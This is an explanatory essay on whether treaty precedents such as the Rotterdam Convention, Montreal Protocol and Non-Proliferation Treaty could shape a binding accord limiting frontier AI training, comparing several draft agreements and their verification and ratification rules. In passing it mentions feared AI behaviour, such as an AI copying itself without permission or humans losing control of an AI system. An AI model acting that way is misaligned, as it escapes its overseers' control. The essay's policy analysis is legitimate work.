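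In 1989 the two organisations added a procedure called prior informed consent. If a country banned a chemical for health or environmental reasons, the organisations could put it on a list and send other governments a summary of the risks. Each government then decided whether to accept imports, and exporting countries were supposed to respect its decision. If Kenya refused a pesticide made in Germany, for example, the German government was expected to make sure its companies knew and complied, but it broke no law if it did nothing.

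Many developing countries wanted a binding rule for that reason. Governments called for one at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, began negotiations in March 1996 and adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998. By then officials had spent years running the voluntary procedure, and the convention kept most of it but made listing a chemical harder. Under the voluntary procedure, a ban by one country could be enough to start the listing process. The convention normally requires bans by countries in two different regions, an expert review and a consensus decision. A few countries have used the consensus rule to keep chrysotile asbestos off the list since 2006.

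The convention needed 50 ratifications and took more than five years to get them. But governments had agreed to apply its new procedure voluntarily in the meantime, so importing countries benefited before the treaty entered into force. Moving from voluntary rules to a binding treaty took about 15 years, roughly seven of them before negotiations began. No disaster comparable to Chernobyl hurried governments, but they had time to find out whether the procedure worked.

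### Research on treaty delays

Korula studied 61 environmental treaties that European countries entered into between 1972 and 1992. She compared the average time from adoption to entry into force, which leaves out negotiations, with national wealth, public concern and spending on environmental research. She names fears about sovereignty and economic cost as obstacles to ratification. One weakness of her measure is that a treaty's date of entry into force depends on many countries. A government that ratifies in six months may still wait years for the others, for reasons unrelated to its own wealth or public opinion.

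A broader list comes from Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, compiled by an advocacy group that works mainly on intellectual property. It covers 50 agreements, 29 of them on intellectual property:

| Agreements | Median ratifications needed | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 29 on intellectual property | 5 | 3.56 years |
| 21 on other subjects | 20 | 1.86 years |

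The intellectual property treaties needed fewer ratifications but took almost twice as long to enter into force, so a low threshold does not ensure a short wait. They may have taken longer because such treaties often require changes to commercial law. Another possible reason is that a threshold of 20 is easy to reach when more than 190 states can join and the subject is popular. The Convention on the Rights of the Child needed 20 ratifications and got them in less than a year, while the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties needed 35 and took more than ten years.

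The list contains at least two errors. It dates the landmine ban's entry into force to 2009 instead of 1999, and the cybercrime convention's to 7 January 2004 instead of 1 July 2004, probably because someone confused the day and the month. Correcting both dates reduces the average wait for the 21 other agreements from 3.4 years to about 2.9 but hardly changes the median, so the median is the better figure. However, the group did not choose its treaties at random.

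### Treaties and codes that failed

These medians understate the wait because they leave out treaties that have not entered into force. Knowledge Ecology International's list included four such treaties, two of which have since entered into force: one on audiovisual performances after almost eight years, and one on the choice of courts after more than ten. Another, the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement of 2011, needs only six ratifications, but the European Parliament rejected it and only Japan has ratified it.

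Such cases are common. By June 1968, 41 of the 179 multilateral treaties deposited with the United Nations had not entered into force, according to the Union of International Associations. Some were probably recent and just needed more time, but nobody could have known which.

Many voluntary rules never become treaties. Governments began negotiating a UN code of conduct for multinational companies in 1977 and gave up in 1992. That same year, they adopted a set of principles on forests after failing to agree on a convention, and there is still no global forest treaty. Looking only at treaties that began as voluntary codes, such as the Rotterdam Convention, makes this outcome seem much more likely than looking at all the voluntary codes of the 1980s would.

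Proposals for AI treaties can have the same bias. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as models for controlling the chips that AI developers need. Both treaties are in force and have inspectors, so they can show how such a system might work but not how likely governments are to create one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) draws on a wider range, including two arms control treaties that later ended, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but it too omits the test ban.

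### Whether AI is similar enough

**Verifiability.** The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, which governments can count. A country multiplies its production of each chemical by a number for the damage that chemical does to ozone, then adds the results, so 100 tonnes of CFC-113 count as 80. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. Computation used to train AI could be similarly countable, because it depends on physical chips from a few suppliers. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that describes it as detectable and quantifiable.

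Dangerous capabilities are much harder to measure. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British AI institute's view that current tests cannot certify a model as safe. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may be a closer parallel here, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons and the convention has no inspectors. It entered into force in under three years, but easy ratification achieves little if a state can break the treaty undetected. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositaries, secretly ran a huge weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

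The chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol were a small part of the chemical industry's business, and companies expected to sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making the covered chemicals. AI companies have no such substitute for more capable models. In this respect AI is more like fossil fuels, where the United States rejected binding limits largely because of their cost. But AI has few leading developers, just as the ozone-depleting chemicals had few leading producers.

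Finke argues that limiting AI would have economic costs like those of environmental rules, but that AI also poses a risk to human survival like that of nuclear or biological weapons. Finke says states accepted nuclear inspections because they believed strongly in the danger of nuclear war. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate AI limits would be equally convinced of the danger of AI, and cites a statement signed by leading AI figures from the United States and China. But governments ratify treaties, and the opinions of scientists and executives are weak evidence of what governments believe.

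According to figures Finke cites, the fastest construction of a data centre for frontier AI took about four months. At that pace, a developer could build five in a row during the median wait of 1.86 years. Since training methods keep improving, a treaty's limit on computation could be obsolete before it takes effect.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol let a two-thirds majority of its parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covered, provided that majority represented at least half of total consumption. A 1990 amendment replaced the consumption condition with a requirement for separate majorities of developing countries and of the other parties. Tighter limits normally bind every party six months later, including those that voted against them, without new ratifications. Experts review the evidence at least every four years. This helped the Protocol keep up with the science, and it now has 198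 parties, according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties. An AI treaty would need much more frequent reviews. Finke also expects governments' views of AI's risks and benefits to change faster than their views in other fields. That would make binding votes harder to accept, because a government that is unsure what it will want in two years has good reason not to let others set its limits.

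## Proposals for a binding accord and what they could reuse

Researchers have written several draft treaties on frontier AI, but governments have not begun negotiating any of them. The proposals range from pausing individual models that fail an audit to banning all large training runs, possibly for decades. Negotiators of an AI Safety Accord could take much of their wording from existing texts, including some that the United States and China have both accepted. They would have to write the thresholds and most of the inspection rules themselves.

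### Three designs

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues published in March 2025, developers could keep training large models unless an audit found an unacceptable risk. Government safety institutes would set the computing threshold for audits and test models at intervals during training, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit each developer's security and management. If the institutes were not convinced that a model was safe enough, the state would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

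That November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a ban that would apply without waiting for an audit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they think that AI developers are not on track to make it safe and that it could wipe out humanity. Their draft agreement has 15 articles with commentary.

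In July 2026 Finke took a similar limit on training as given and asked how states should relax it or leave.

| | Conditional treaty, March 2025 | Superintelligence draft, November 2025 | Finke's exit rules, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Models above a computing threshold, with no number given | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that would make AI more capable or violations harder to detect | Training above a computing cap, with no number given |
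| What triggers the limit | Institutes find the risk unacceptable | The size of the training run, or the subject of the research | The size of the training run |
| Who verifies | Safety institutes, accredited auditors and possibly an international inspectorate | A new technical body, alongside separate American and Chinese efforts | No system of its own; reputation is the main reason to comply |
| How states join | No procedure, but the United States and China must take part | The United States and China lead; others join partly to keep access to AI chips | No procedure; assumes NATO members and China sign |
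| How states leave | No rule | 12 months' notice, and the state gives up or disables its large chip clusters | Four months' notice after extraordinary events; the agreement ends after five years unless extended |

The second and third designs differ most in what happens if governments cannot agree. The superintelligence draft has no end date, so restrictions continue until its governing council agrees to relax them. Under Finke's rules, a new organisation proposes conditions for raising the cap. If the parties have not accepted any after five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government that wanted to resume large training runs would therefore only have to refuse an extension. Finke acknowledges that under a fixed time limit, developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing to scale up.

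### How the superintelligence draft would work

Developers could train models below 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need permission, and above 10²⁴ they could not train unless the technical body granted an exception, such as for medical technology. Further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect could not exceed 10²³ operations.

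The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, according to Scher and colleagues, so an owner who stayed under this threshold would need nearly two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴.

Suppose a French company wanted to train a translation model with 10²³ operations. It would first give the technical body its code, data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then visit the data centre, check that the company used only approved techniques, and approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors could refuse. France would have no equivalent right unless it joined the Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China.

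The ban on research follows from the limit on training, because research can reduce the computation a model needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 10²² in just over four years, and developers could then build it without permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched about two years of ordinary progress.

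### Earlier drafts and public campaigns

Some earlier proposals would let a joint international laboratory train larger models than companies could. In a draft by Tolga Bilge, only the laboratory could train models above 10²³ operations, and even it could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues, who review the draft, reject such an exemption. Robert Trager and others propose certifying countries instead of approving models. An international organisation would check whether each country enforced common standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

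Campaigners have mostly asked for an agreement without drafting one. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. Their examples included controlling nuclear weapons and copying itself without permission. Governments have made political promises about AI and nuclear weapons but have no general agreement on red lines, and the deadline is weeks away. Another statement in late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it was safe. The superintelligence draft puts that demand into legal form.

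In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that calls for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The Brussels Times reported that members wanted the agreement to cover technologies with global implications for security and society, and the EU to take a leading role. Most of the resolution is about AI in the EU's own institutions and elections. Its supporters also want safeguards that start at the development stage without unduly holding back innovation, according to Calea Europeană's *Parlamentul European cere reguli mai stricte pentru utilizarea inteligenței artificiale*.

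The nuclear model may suit the EU less well than its parliament expects. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons and barred the other parties from acquiring any. A close copy for AI would protect the lead of the United States and China, but the parliament's resolution also asks the EU to expand its own AI technology. The vote does not start negotiations, which only the Council can authorise.

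### An accord, clause by clause

The table lists the closest existing text for each clause an accord would need. Some of these texts are about AI, and others are treaties from other fields.

| Clause | Closest existing text | Position of the United States and China | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | OECD definition of an AI system | The United States adheres; China does not | An agreed definition of frontier AI |
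| Risk recognition | Bletchley Declaration | Both endorsed it | Nothing essential |
| Thresholds | Seoul ministers' promise to identify them | The United States endorsed it; China did not | The thresholds |
| Testing | Council of Europe convention, Article 16 | The United States has signed; China has not | Required tests and a standard for passing |
| Incident notice | 1986 convention on nuclear accidents | Both are parties | A definition of an AI incident |
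| Scientific advice | UN resolution creating the scientific panel | Both let it pass; the United States later opposed the panel's members | Access to unpublished test results |
| Verification | Chemical Weapons Convention | Both are parties | Methods for checking how chips are used |
| Review | Montreal Protocol | Both are parties | A much faster timetable |
| Entry into force | Paris Agreement's rule on emissions shares | Both joined in 2016; the United States has left | A measure of each country's importance |
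| Exit | Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X | Both are parties | Rules for a departing state's chips |

The two powers have accepted stronger duties in other fields than in AI. For example, they let international inspectors into chemical plants but have promised each other very little about AI models.

An accord could reuse the OECD's definition of AI, but superintelligence is much harder to define. Scher and colleagues describe it in the operative articles of their draft as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its computing limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to count operations. The counting rule uses whichever of two methods gives the higher total, so a developer cannot get under a threshold by changing the precision of its calculations.

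The proposal's statement of risk expresses alarm at the prospect of "the deaths of all people". The Bletchley Declaration's milder warning of catastrophic harm would be enough for a preamble, which only has to explain why the duties exist, and the United States and China have both already endorsed it.

No group of governments has agreed on a point at which training must stop. The EU's figure of 10²⁵ operations only triggers extra duties, and the Seoul commitments left companies to set their own thresholds. Negotiators would also need a way to update any threshold they chose. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest running a broad set of ability tests and changing the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier level of performance with less computation. This would keep the threshold tied to what models can do. They would also add a large safety margin because such tests are still imprecise.

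The Council of Europe's convention requires testing only "where appropriate", and a stricter clause would have to specify what counts as passing. In their review, Scholefield and colleagues discuss Luca Righetti's point that a model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can answer them may still not help a novice build a weapon. Righetti suggests a trial that compares novices with and without the model. The trial would be slow and expensive, but a government would find its result hard to dismiss.

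An accord could also require developers to prove that the risk is below a set level. The American nuclear regulator, for instance, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. Reactor engineers can estimate that chance from experience with parts such as pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable basis for estimating the risk of losing control of an AI system.

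A clause requiring states to report AI incidents is probably the easiest to write, because negotiators could model it on the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and the United States and China have already agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Negotiators would still have to define what counts as an incident.

An accord could take scientific advice from the UN panel or the International AI Safety Report, but developers are not required to give data to either. The superintelligence draft would let its technical body test models trained under the agreement and use the results to adjust the thresholds.

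Scher and colleagues borrow from arms control for their verification proposals. Parties would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other surveillance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Each party would declare its chip clusters within 120 days and update the list every 90 days. Inspectors could visit a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, up to 20 times a year in each country.

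But such an inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is better: an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Each power's own intelligence gathering would partly make up for the draft's weakness, but it cannot replace a visit to a data centre.

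The Montreal Protocol's parties can tighten its limits without new ratifications, and an AI accord would need the same power. In the superintelligence draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council can also amend the treaty itself without asking the other parties. This goes far beyond the Protocol's rule and would probably deter many states from joining.

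Existing treaties contain many exit clauses that an accord could reuse, but most are for a state that wants to leave early. None of the earlier agreements that Finke surveyed specified criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. North Korea invoked the Non-Proliferation Treaty's clause on extraordinary events to announce its withdrawal, which many states still do not recognise. Omitting a withdrawal clause would not always prevent withdrawal, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows a state to leave a treaty without one.

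Finke chose a withdrawal notice period of four months so that members could respond if an outside country started building a rival data centre. That is shorter than about 70 per cent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements. The superintelligence draft requires 12 months because it focuses more on the risk from the departing state, which would already have chips and researchers. The paper also mentions switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, but the draft agreement does not include them.

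### Whose ratification a computing rule would require

An accord could enter into force once states with a certain share of the world's AI computing power had ratified it, much as the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement used shares of emissions. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters they had tracked up to March 2025, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent, although their dataset covered only a fraction of the world's total.

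A country's ratification is indispensable if the others cannot reach the required share of computing power without it. Countries other than the United States hold 25 per cent, so any threshold above that needs American ratification. China's ratification is needed only if the threshold is above 85 per cent, the share held by all other countries. With a 55 per cent threshold like the one in the Paris Agreement, the United States could meet the computing-power requirement alone, and the accord could enter into force without China.

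An 88 per cent threshold would require both powers and no other country, since together they have 90 per cent. A threshold above 90 per cent would also require some of the other countries, which would give those countries bargaining power.

This works only because China's share is larger than that of all the other countries combined. If the shares were 80 per cent for the United States, 8 for China and 12 for the rest, the threshold would have to exceed 92 per cent to make China indispensable. The two powers would have only 88 per cent between them, so they would also need other countries. New data centres in Europe and the Gulf could shift the shares this way before an accord was ready.

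The shares are also hard to measure. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. An American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates could count toward either country's share. Governments would also need the figures before the accord entered into force, when inspectors could not yet check them.

Negotiators could avoid all this by naming the United States and China in the clause and requiring a modest number of other states as well, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with three nuclear powers. Either country could then block the accord, but either could also block it under a computing rule strict enough to require both.

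### Objections and the proposers' replies

Scher and colleagues argue that compliance could be verified, though many people doubt it. They say frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a small number of suppliers. An H100 chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the data centre's heat and power lines. They also argue that inspectors could limit some chips to running existing models by connecting them with slow cables, because training needs far more data to move between chips.

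The reply is convincing for very large training runs but much less so for research. The authors estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them, and they propose offering asylum to whistleblowers. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. They also concede that it is unclear how well inspectors could monitor the use of existing models. In August 2025 they thought this mattered less, because models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. By their reasoning, monitoring has become harder with each more capable generation of models since then.

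Another objection is that limits on AI would deprive people of new medicines and economic growth. The superintelligence draft would let people keep using current models and would encourage specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But between 50 and 100 models already exceeded its main threshold in mid-2025, so companies would need an exception to train comparable models again. The conditional treaty would preserve far more of these benefits if most models passed their audits, but it depends on tests that Scholefield and colleagues admit cannot certify a model as safe.

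Whether the treaty is worth its drawbacks depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. Someone who thinks the risk is one in 10,000 could accept this reasoning and still reject the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to it.

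Critics also fear that a treaty would concentrate power in the states that enforced it. The proposal argues that the current path is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This addresses the worry about company executives better than the worry about governments, because two states would decide which training runs the rest of the world could carry out, and countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips.

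The draft also authorises "Protective Actions" against any country that appears to be building superintelligence, including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. States would have to try other measures first unless time was short, and the council would review each action afterwards. The stated justification is self-defence under the UN Charter, with the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites cited as a precedent. Many international lawyers would disagree, since the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that has not joined it. This article would probably be the hardest for any parliament to approve.

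Finally, countries that stay outside an accord could gain from its members' restraint. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did nothing about others, they might have a couple of years before someone else caught up. Proposals to prevent this include controlling chip exports, imposing sanctions and offering members access to AI infrastructure. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement, which supports using market access as an incentive. But these measures would not work against the United States or China. If either country stayed out, an accord that froze training would mostly restrain that country's rivals.

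### A framework treaty or a narrow one

José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend a framework convention, followed by protocols on particular subjects, because separate treaties could overlap or conflict. To keep the convention from remaining vague, they would start by listing the protocols, setting dates to negotiate them, and creating the institution that checks compliance. Another group of researchers has proposed nine possible protocols, which cover sharing AI's benefits as well as its risks. A broad convention would give countries without frontier AI developers a reason to join.

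The ozone layer is the usual example of success. Governments signed a framework convention in 1985 that mainly committed them to research and cooperation, then agreed on limits in Montreal two years later. Finke thinks AI is moving too fast for that order and would reverse it, with states restricting training first and then spending years working out when to relax the restrictions. The restrictions would already be in place if the later negotiations were slow, but governments would have to accept the most demanding obligation before knowing how long it would last.

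A narrow treaty would cover one subject and might include only two states. Scher and colleagues expect that governments would split their long draft into several agreements, as governments did with nuclear weapons. They also sketch a gradual path that begins with a joint declaration by the United States and China, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure communications and notify each other before major training runs, with limits on training coming later.

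The two governments have so far agreed to set up one of these measures, the incident channel. A short treaty could require them to use it and to give advance notice of large training runs. These duties would not require a company to stop anything, and they would give officials practice in exchanging the information that a later limit on training would depend on. Other states could join without getting a veto over the text.

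Governments that agree to a narrow treaty might never go further, especially if it made them feel they had dealt with the problem. A framework convention carries the same risk, because governments can ratify it and then refuse every protocol. It would probably also take longer to negotiate, since more countries would want their own subjects included.
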